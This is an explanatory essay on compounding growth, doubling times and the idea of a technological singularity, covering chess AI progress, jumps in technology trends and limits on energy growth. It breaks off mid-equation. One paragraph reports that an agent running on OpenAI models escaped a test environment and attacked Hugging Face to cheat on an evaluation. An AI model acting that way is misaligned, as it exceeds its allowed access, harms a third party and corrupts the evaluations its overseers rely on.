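# Compounding growth and the idea of a singularity in computing and energy use

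## What do growth rates, doubling times and "singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed future time when technology changes too fast for people to follow or predict, usually because machines have begun to improve machines. People who expect one often cite compounding growth as evidence, especially Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Energy use also compounds, but far more slowly. At 1 percent a year, it takes about 70 years to double. Both are examples of exponential growth, and writers have cited both as signs of a coming sudden transition. Whether either is such a sign depends a good deal on what the terms mean and on some simple arithmetic with logarithms.

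### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its yearly increase is proportional to its size. The computer scientist Ed Felten uses a bank account as his example in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. At 1 percent interest the bank adds 1 percent of whatever the balance happens to be, so the sum it adds rises along with the balance. Write the growth rate as a fraction g (0.01 for 1 percent). A quantity that starts at Q₀ then reaches, after t years,

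Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the number of years it takes to get from Q₀ to 2Q₀. Putting that into the formula gives 2Q₀ = Q₀ × (1 + g)^T. The starting size cancels, which leaves (1 + g)^T = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Because Q₀ has dropped out, the doubling time is the same however large the quantity gets. A quantity growing at 1 percent a year takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from one million to two million.

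For small growth rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, because ln(1 + g) is almost equal to g and ln 2 is about 0.69. The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, thought this rule should be "a central part of the educational repertoire of every American". In his example, growth of 5 percent a year doubles a quantity in 14 years, quadruples it in 28 and multiplies it by sixteen in 56.

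| Growth per year | Doubling time | Shortcut (70 ÷ rate) | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 years | 70 years | 2.7 |
| 1.3% | 53.7 years | 53.8 years | 3.6 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.3 years | 19 |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 10 years | 868 |
| 41.4% | 2 years | 1.7 years | about 1,100,000,000,000,000 |

The last row is Moore's law. Solving the same equation for g converts a doubling time back into a growth rate, g = 2^(1/T) − 1. With T = 2, g is √2 − 1, or about 41 percent a year. This is less than 50 percent because the second year's growth builds on the first year's. The shortcut is already off by 15 percent at this rate, so the full formula is better for fast-growing quantities.

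Some authors, including Bartlett in his appendix, write the same growth as Q₀ × e^(kt), where k is a continuous rate and the doubling time is exactly ln 2 / k. The two rates are related by k = ln(1 + g). The difference is negligible at 1 percent a year, but for Moore's law k is about 35 percent and g is 41 percent, so one author's k and another's g can seem to disagree when they describe the same growth.

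Errors in a doubling time also compound. Felten takes Moore's law to mean that computing speed and capacity double every 18 months, or grow about 60 percent a year, and calculates that this produces roughly a ten-billion-fold increase over fifty years. Doubling every two years would instead produce 25 doublings in that time, or about a 34-million-fold increase, which is smaller by a factor of around 300.

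The curves for growth at 1 percent and at 41 percent have the same shape. Stretching the time axis of the 41 percent curve about 35 times makes it match the 1 percent curve. Any argument for a coming upheaval that relies only on growth being exponential therefore applies as much to the slow case as to the fast one.

### Why exponentials look straight on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary graph each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount: 10, 20, 30. On a logarithmic scale each step multiplies by the same amount: 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor every year, so every year it climbs the same distance on such a scale, and the result is a straight line. The algebra agrees. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives

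log Q = log Q₀ + t × log(1 + g)

which is the equation of a line with slope log(1 + g). A faster exponential is a steeper line. The "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential seems to turn upward on an ordinary graph, disappears.

A logarithmic scale can also be used to test whether growth is exponential, since only growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a biology lesson from the University of Maryland, uses the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 as an example. They look steep on an ordinary scale, but the factor from each to the next falls from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so the line gets less steep on a logarithmic scale. If the factors rise instead, the line gets steeper and the growth is faster than exponential.

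### S-curves and hyperbolas

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, slows after its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre Verhulst first published its equation, which the calculus textbook from OpenStax applies to the deer of Kentucky:

dQ/dt = r × Q × (1 − Q/K)

The left side is the speed of growth at a given moment. K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity, and r is the rate at which the herd would grow if food and space were unlimited. When Q is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As Q approaches K, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it.

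With a ceiling of 100, a start of 1, and an r that would double the quantity every period if nothing held it back, the series runs 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1, 83.8, 91.2. Unchecked doubling would have reached 1,024 by the same point. The largest single gain is the step from 39.3 to 56.4, which crosses half the ceiling, where growth under the equation is fastest. The first few terms are close to the 1, 2, 4, 8 of unchecked doubling, which is why fitting an S-curve to a young trend is so hard.

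Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the other direction. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a compact example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and suppose the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never add up to more than 4 years, yet infinitely many doublings fit inside them. A simple formula passes through all these points:

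Q(t) = 4 / (4 − t)

The formula gives 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half and 16 after three and three-quarters. At t = 4 it divides by zero, so that date is a mathematical singularity, a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would prevent any real machine from reaching that point, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before they reached those limits.

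Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time, so that doubling times shorten. Shorter doubling times alone do not produce a singularity. If successive doublings take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the doubling times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date.

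Felten makes this point about superexponential growth and adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows that way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments, writing that population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. At those rates, the doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to 70. If Christiano's figures are even roughly right, Felten's claim about history is wrong, but his mathematics is unaffected. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise for ever.

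### How "singularity" came to mean a technological event

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer, about the ever accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The remark mentions neither a growth rate nor intelligent machines. Later authors have printed it as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave no date for the conversation and put no quotation marks around the remark.

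The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

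Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word to the mechanism. By his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where he wrote that the coming change would be as hard to see through as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

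In that paper, Vinge used the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware improvement only to estimate when the event would come. The runaway that follows comes from Good's loop of machines designing machines, and would be just as fast if the hardware had taken a century longer to arrive.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made growth curves central to the idea of a singularity. His book *The Singularity Is Near* made the term popular. Its opening chapter, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. To explain the word, he draws the graph of y = 1/x, which rises without limit as x approaches zero. He concedes that his own curves do not do this. Mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. The change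 only looks like a break to observers who cannot keep up with it. For information technology, Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is superexponential, but it still has a finite value on every date.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) dismissed the idea of a singularity as a simple-minded extrapolation of existing exponential growth to its logical conclusion. This criticism is fair for forecasts based on trend lines, but it does not apply to Good's argument, which uses no trend line and depends on whether machines can design better machines.

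Chalmers sorted the confusing uses of "singularity" by how strong a claim each involves. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity at a particular time, as in Yudkowsky's four-year example. He took the core meaning to be Good's intelligence explosion, which falls between these two and may or may not involve infinities.

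### What physicists mean by it

Vinge borrowed the image of a black hole from physics, where "singularity" has a more guarded meaning than the image suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometrical structure of space and time, and notes that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes such breakdowns unavoidable in some real circumstances. Stephen Hawking, whom the Long Now Foundation quotes in describing Vinge's metaphor, wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would fail at a singularity, and the metaphor draws on that failure of prediction.

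Many physicists treat a singularity as a failure of the theory. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun. A quick calculation showed that in far less than a second the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus, where the distance would be zero and the attraction infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut likewise regards the singularity at the centre of a black hole as shorthand for a core that some better theory will describe without infinities.

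Hut then applies the lesson to technology, arguing that if a forecast ends in a division by zero, some new regularity must set in first. This argument works well for a hyperbola such as 4 / (4 − t), but less well for Moore's law, which he also has in mind, because an exponential never divides by zero. An exponential forecast can still go wrong if someone extends it past the range in which it holds, and the formula doesn't show where that range ends.

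A constant growth rate cannot support the strict sense of "singularity", since (1 + g)^t is finite for every t, whether g is 1 percent or 41. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that improve machines. A constant rate is no evidence that such a loop has started, because the rate would rise if the loop sped up progress. The loose sense, a sudden transition, is harder to settle because it depends on people as well as on the curve. A transition is sudden in this sense if something goes from minor to dominant faster than the people and institutions affected can adapt, and the definition of exponential growth does not rule that out.

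## Can steady growth produce a sudden change?

Kurzweil attached great importance to the knee of the curve, although it vanishes on a logarithmic scale. In a passage that the blogger amitp (2005) quoted while reading *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth is almost unnoticeable at first, but that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blogger objected that exponential curves do not have knees. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether steady growth can have sudden effects, because those also depend on the limits or thresholds that the growing quantity reaches.

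### Why the knee moves

Take the growth formula Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^t and look at the same quantity s years later:

Q(t + s) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^(t + s) = (1 + g)^s × Q(t)

When a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, any later stretch of its curve is an earlier stretch of the same length multiplied by a constant. Scaling the vertical axis to fit the data cancels that constant, so a graph of the thirty years to 2000 looks identical to a graph of the thirty years to 2030.

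The position of the apparent knee depends on where the graph ends. Suppose the eye places the knee where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height. The curve then has to grow tenfold before the right-hand edge, which takes ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every two years, that is 6.6 years, so the knee appears in 1993 if the graph ends in 2000 and in 2013 if it ends in 2020. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom amitp also quoted, wrote that if the graph is plotted again in five years, the knee will have moved forward five years.

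At 1 percent annual growth, the knee would be 231 years before the right edge of the graph. A graph covering one century would show only a gently bending line.

The blogger also called exponentials "scale-free", but a commenter, Keith Duggar, pointed out that they have a scale, the doubling time. An exponential has no characteristic date, because stretching the vertical axis has the same effect as sliding the curve sideways.

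### A singularity that is always near

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the singularity on the grounds that the knee of an exponential curve moves when the graph is extended. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he wrote that if the singularity is the near-vertical part of the graph, it appears at whatever date the graph ends. He included drawings by Philip Winston in which a curve looks vertical after 30 years. Extending the graph by ten years makes that point look flat, and the curve now looks vertical at the new end. With a two-year doubling time, ten more years make the graph 32 times taller, so the old peak is about 3 percent of the new height.

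Kelly's other example is less sound. Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each major event in biological and technological history happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall along a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, where the gap between events seemed to vanish. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

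Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is an ordinary one and the technology driving the growth will not saturate. He is right about the axes, but the chart shows hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. Its gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, as they do for Yudkowsky's self-improving designers, and in that pattern the date is special. Franklin's graph would have been straight only if his list of major events had crowded towards 1800 as Kurzweil's does towards the present. It may well have, since people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones, but in that case the line reflects how people choose events.

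Kelly also argued that people living through a great transition cannot perceive it. Language transformed human life, but people acquired it in small, continuous steps, and only their descendants could see a break. He expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary for the same reason.

In early 2026 a reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that phase transitions have little to do with rates of change. Water that warms steadily still boils at a particular temperature, and the rules by which people coordinate might likewise shift abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the two ideas, and wrote that "we could have a phase transition any day now".

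Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, still uses the word "singularity" while describing progress as smooth. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. This description is accurate for fast growth. A quantity that doubles every two years will be 32 times its current size in ten years and was 1/32 of its current size ten years ago. A quantity that grows 1 percent a year will be only about 10 percent larger in ten years and was about 9 percent smaller ten years ago, so its curve does not look vertical in either direction.

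In Altman's account the singularity "happens bit by bit". People are amazed when a machine writes a good paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a novel. He expects people to adapt to almost anything, as they did to the job changes of the industrial revolution, though he concedes that whole classes of jobs will go away. He bases his view that a takeoff has begun on feedback loops, such as AI that speeds up AI research and robots that build robots. A constant growth rate would not be evidence for these loops, or for Good's.

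*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said this was not a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's gradual version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's, although Kurzweil had written that growth contains no rupture. If every new capability counts as a further sign that a gradual singularity has begun, it is hard to say what would show that it has not.

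### Fixed thresholds

Kurzweil's reply to Kelly contains the best answer to the claim that no point on the curve matters. He granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but gave the example of the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew at the same percentage rate from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and that growth changed daily life.

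The difference is the number of people in the world, which hardly changed in those ten years. Human lifetimes, brains and many institutions are also roughly fixed in size compared with a fast exponential. A commenter on the amitp post suggested defining the knee in this way, as the point where a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, but conceded that the definition is too loose to support predictions.

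The speed of the approach to such a threshold, at least, has an exact formula. Call the threshold K and start the clock when the quantity is at a tenth of it. The quantity reaches K when

(K / 10) × (1 + g)^t = K

K cancels, which leaves (1 + g)^t = 10, and so

t = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

This formula, which located the knee, always gives about 3.3 doubling times. The table applies it to four growth rates. Researchers have measured the fastest, a doubling every 129 days, for an indicator of AI progress.

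| Growth | From a tenth of the threshold to the threshold | From a hundredth | Multiple over a four-year term of office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 231 years | 463 years | 1.04 |
| 7% a year | 34 years | 68 years | 1.3 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 4 |
| Doubling every 129 days | 14 months | 28 months | about 2,600 |

A quantity growing at 1 percent a year takes about 230 years, or some nine generations, to rise from a tenth of a threshold to the threshold itself. If it doubles every two years, the same rise takes about seven years. Both curves are equally smooth, but the growth rate determines whether the crossing is quick by human standards. This is why an argument that works for computer chips can fail for energy use.

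In a French children's riddle, a lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The owner plans to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29. On day 25 it covers only about 3 percent of the pond, so the problem doesn't look urgent.

Fast growth also makes the exact height of a threshold less important. Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed to imitate a human brain ran from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, a hundredfold range. If computing power doubles every two years, this uncertainty shifts the date of reaching the threshold by only 13 years, compared with more than four centuries at 1 percent growth a year. However, his figures covered only hardware, and he treated software as a separate problem, so a computer could reach these speeds without reaching any particular level of ability.

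If the threshold K also grows, at a rate h, the time to close a tenfold gap becomes ln 10 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h)). A quantity growing at 3 percent a year would take about 236 years to reach a threshold growing at 2 percent a year. If the two rates are equal, the gap never closes.

### Horses and chess

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk published in December 2025, Andy Jones gives two historical cases of steady progress that had a sudden result. Jones was one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic. He says that steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, with no effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

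Official US counts of horses and mules on farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to 19 million in 1930, 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960, so the collapse took closer to four decades than two.

The threshold formula doesn't explain even the slower version. An engine that improves by 20 percent a decade takes 126 years to go from a tenth as useful as a horse to equally useful. In the forty years when the horses vanished, engines would only have doubled in quality. Something else must have made the change so fast, most likely that owners had a reason to switch at about the same time. Once a tractor does a job more cheaply than a team of horses, it does so for nearly every farmer with the same job. A modest improvement near the point of equality can then displace most of the animals.

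Engines also did not match horses at every job at the same time. James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower, a unit based on how much work a horse could do pumping water from a mine, so engines could already replace horses at pumping in the eighteenth century. Yet *Horse Power*, from the American museum The Henry Ford, shows an 1886 catalogue with a grain thresher that could run on either a steam engine or horses walking in a circle. The engines that finally replaced horses were mostly petrol engines in cars, lorries and tractors, a newer kind of machine than Jones's single trend suggests.

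Chess has better data. Jones states that computers improved by 50 Elo points a year for forty years, so that a grandmaster who won 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90 percent ten years later. In Elo, the chess rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a gain of 50 points multiplies the computer's odds by 10^(50/400), or 1.33. The odds therefore grow exponentially, by 33 percent a year, while the rating rises in a straight line. At that rate, the threshold formula gives 8 years for the computer's odds to go from ten to one against to even.

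Jones's rate holds up well. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has ranked programs since 1984, when the best one scored 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The average gain was 54 points a year. Progress was also smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program was never ten or more years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The largest departure was four years, in 2008, when the association tested a strong new program and introduced faster computers at the same time.

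His figure of ten years is too short. Going from 90 percent wins to 90 percent losses changes the odds by a factor of 81, which takes about 15 years at 50 rating points a year. The starting date is also doubtful, at least for the best players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, could only draw a match 4–4 with a program running on commercially available hardware.

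All this measures the computer against one opponent of fixed strength, but human players differ enormously. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level in 1957 to a rating above the best human's in 2006. Tim Tyler had argued in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that machines would overtake people gradually, because there is no single level of human intelligence to cross. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* that he had been convinced by the opposite argument, that AI would pass through the human range very quickly, until he saw the chess record.

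Other tasks took less time. Go programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) also reported about 20 years from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and 3 years from untrained to trained human level in image recognition. If the strongest person is R times better than the weakest, steady growth at an annual rate g takes ln R / ln(1 + g) years to get from the weakest person's level to the strongest's. Chess took so long despite fairly fast exponential growth because the gap between a beginner and the highest-rated human is about 2,080 rating points, or odds of about 160,000 to one.

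Jones's own job had a much narrower range. In 2024 he and other early employees at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. In December the company's AI, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80 percent of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming. Claude was by then answering 30,000 a month, so most were questions that nobody had previously asked Jones and his colleagues. The staff had nothing to buy and could switch as soon as the answers were good enough, whereas a farmer in 1920 first had to find the money for a tractor.

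### Jumps in technological trends

In the chess record, the ratings never jumped, but the consequence was sudden. Some technologies do improve abruptly, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, tried to find out how often this happens. The researchers started with around ninety suggestions of abrupt change, many of them from the public (AI Impacts, 2019). From these they developed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

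They measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The group counted a jump of more than ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years as a large one. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

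Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those jumps. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat these shares as roughly an upper bound for technology in general. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in the average trend.

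Katja Grace (2020) examined the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*, and in two of them steady growth produced a jump. The first is the non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range, but their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of gains in speed to the record at once, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

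The intercontinental missile of 1957 followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The fastest aircraft in the group's record of Atlantic crossings had flown at 288 knots, so any missile that could make the trip would be far faster. Grace thinks an observer who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump.

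The 1858 telegraph cable shows how much a threshold depends on the task. For a message of 140 characters, it was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend that ships had set. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Other jumps had little to do with thresholds in a steady trend. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because of newly discovered physics and a vast wartime budget. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. As far as Grace can tell, it was built that large because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It lost money for years. Its size was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes exponential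 growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, so the size of a jump depends on which curve the researcher expects to continue.

Discontinuities often came with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the old growth rate may no longer apply after a discontinuity.

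The study looked for breaks in measurements, so it can't show how often steady growth upsets people's lives. It classes the rise of chess programs as a smooth trend, though they ended human supremacy at the game. It also found no jump in the effect of penicillin on syphilis deaths. The steamship Great Eastern is one of its ten great jumps, but the ship changed rather little.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

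Kurzweil has long held that the future surprises people because they assume change will continue at its recent pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that this century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" instead of 100. That is roughly the total if the pace doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final pace.

Experiments support him on the psychology. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the start of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors grew with the growth rate, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing things improved the answers. For example, someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and keeps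 adding 8 will guess 56 for the fifth number after 16, when doubling gives 512.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the same error in American household surveys. People tended to underestimate the interest rate that a loan's repayments implied. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for many other differences between households. This correlation is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be, but it suggests that the error persists when people's own money is involved.

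The bias matters much more for fast growth than for slow growth. Someone who knows this year's increase might assume the same amount will be added every year. At 1 percent annual growth, their ten-year forecast would be too low by less than half a percent. For a quantity that doubles every two years, they would predict a fivefold increase, but the actual increase would be 32-fold. Straight-line thinking can therefore explain why people who saw computers improving every year were still surprised by how far they got, but it can hardly explain surprise at a decade of growth in energy use.

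The bias is also no reason to expect any particular exponential to continue. A forecaster who has fully overcome it will overshoot if the growth slows into an S-curve, as the physicist Theodore Modis expects of computing. Correct forecasts also do not by themselves give people enough time to adapt. If everyone knew that a technology would go from a tenth of some threshold to the threshold in 14 months, nobody would be surprised when it got there, but a student who started a three-year degree on the first day would still have nearly two years left.

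## Where does growth of 1 percent a year lead?

Growth of 1 percent a year is hard to notice over a decade, but in a thousand years it multiplies a quantity by about 21,000, and in three thousand years by about 9 trillion. Since the 1960s, physicists and astronomers have used such figures to work out when human energy use would match the output of the Sun, or when its heat would make the Earth uninhabitable. For a limit M times the present level, the threshold formula becomes

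t = ln M / ln(1 + g)

At 1 percent, that is 231 years for each tenfold increase.

### From the Earth to the galaxy

In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how powerful a transmitter another civilisation would need for astronomers on Earth to pick up its signals. The power required was very large, and he sorted civilisations into three types by their energy use. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) quotes his definitions. A Type I civilisation has technology "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilisation can harness the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and a Type III civilisation has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

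Kardashev calculated that growth of 1 percent a year would bring humanity to the Sun's output in 3,200 years and to a galaxy's in 5,800. These limits are 10^14 and 10^25 times the Type I level, so the formula gives

ln(10^14) / ln(1.01) = 32.24 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,240 years

ln(10^25) / ln(1.01) = 57.56 / 0.00995 ≈ 5,785 years

Rounded to the nearest century, both results match Kardashev's. Going from the energy output of one star to that of a galaxy is a hundred-billion-fold increase, but at 1 percent a year it takes only about 2,500 years. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no civilisation could collect the galaxy's energy that quickly. Growth at 1 percent would therefore have to stop before energy use reached Kardashev's last figure.

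Nielsen points out that Kardashev wrote that humanity had already reached Type I, though later writers often say it has not. The usual version follows the astronomer Carl Sagan, who put Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts and rated the Earth at about 0.7. Kardashev called his own estimates "of no more than a tentative nature".

The physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) had already used the same growth rate in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, where he wrote that population and industry could expand by a factor of 10^12 in "say 3000 years" at 1 percent a year. The formula gives 2,777 years. He also calculated that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would require as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and that its material could form a shell around the Sun two to three metres thick, at twice the Earth's distance. The shell would absorb sunlight and give off infrared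 radiation, which astronomers could look for around other stars.

Dyson called 3,000 years "quite short" in comparison with the lifetimes of stars. If industrial growth takes a few thousand years and stars last for billions, any civilisation that astronomers find has probably finished growing. He said explicitly that he was not arguing this would happen in our own solar system.

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, used a faster rate in Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011). He chose 2.3 percent a year because it multiplies energy use by ten every century, and started from 12 terawatts, or 12 trillion watts. After 275 years, people would need to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels that turned 20 percent of the light into electricity. Panels that converted all the light, covering both land and sea, would meet demand for 400 years. Enclosing the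 Sun to capture all its energy would allow growth for 1,350 years, and capturing the energy of every star in the galaxy would allow it for about 2,500. At 1 percent, each limit would take about 2.3 times as long to reach, so people would need to cover all the land with the 20 percent panels after around 630 years.

When Murphy repeated the exercise in 2022, he started from 18 terawatts, and UC San Diego reported nearly the same results: 400 years for energy use to match the sunlight reaching the Earth and 1,300 to match the Sun's total output. At 2.3 percent growth, raising the starting level by half brings any limit only 18 years closer, whereas halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time to every limit. In the original essay, Murphy called his assumptions "deeply flawed". He expected growth to slow as population levelled off, and meant the absurd results as an argument against assuming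 that growth would continue.

### How waste heat limits energy use

A new energy source, such as nuclear fusion, would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air, and a computer warms the room. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) work out what this heat would do to an Earth-like planet.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at S = 1,360 watts per square metre. The planet intercepts it over a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius, but its surface is four times as large, 4πR². The average over the surface is therefore S/4, or 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects a fraction A of this, about 30 percent, and absorbs the rest:

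(S/4) × (1 − A) = 340 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre

The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law states that a perfectly radiating surface gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If more heat arrives than leaves, the surface warms until the two are equal. For a planet without an atmosphere, σT⁴ = 238 gives 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. The Earth's actual average is about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, because its atmosphere absorbs some of the outgoing radiation and sends part of it back down. Balbi and Lingam represent this greenhouse effect by a factor τ, the effective share of the surface's radiation that escapes. With waste heat Q added, the balance is

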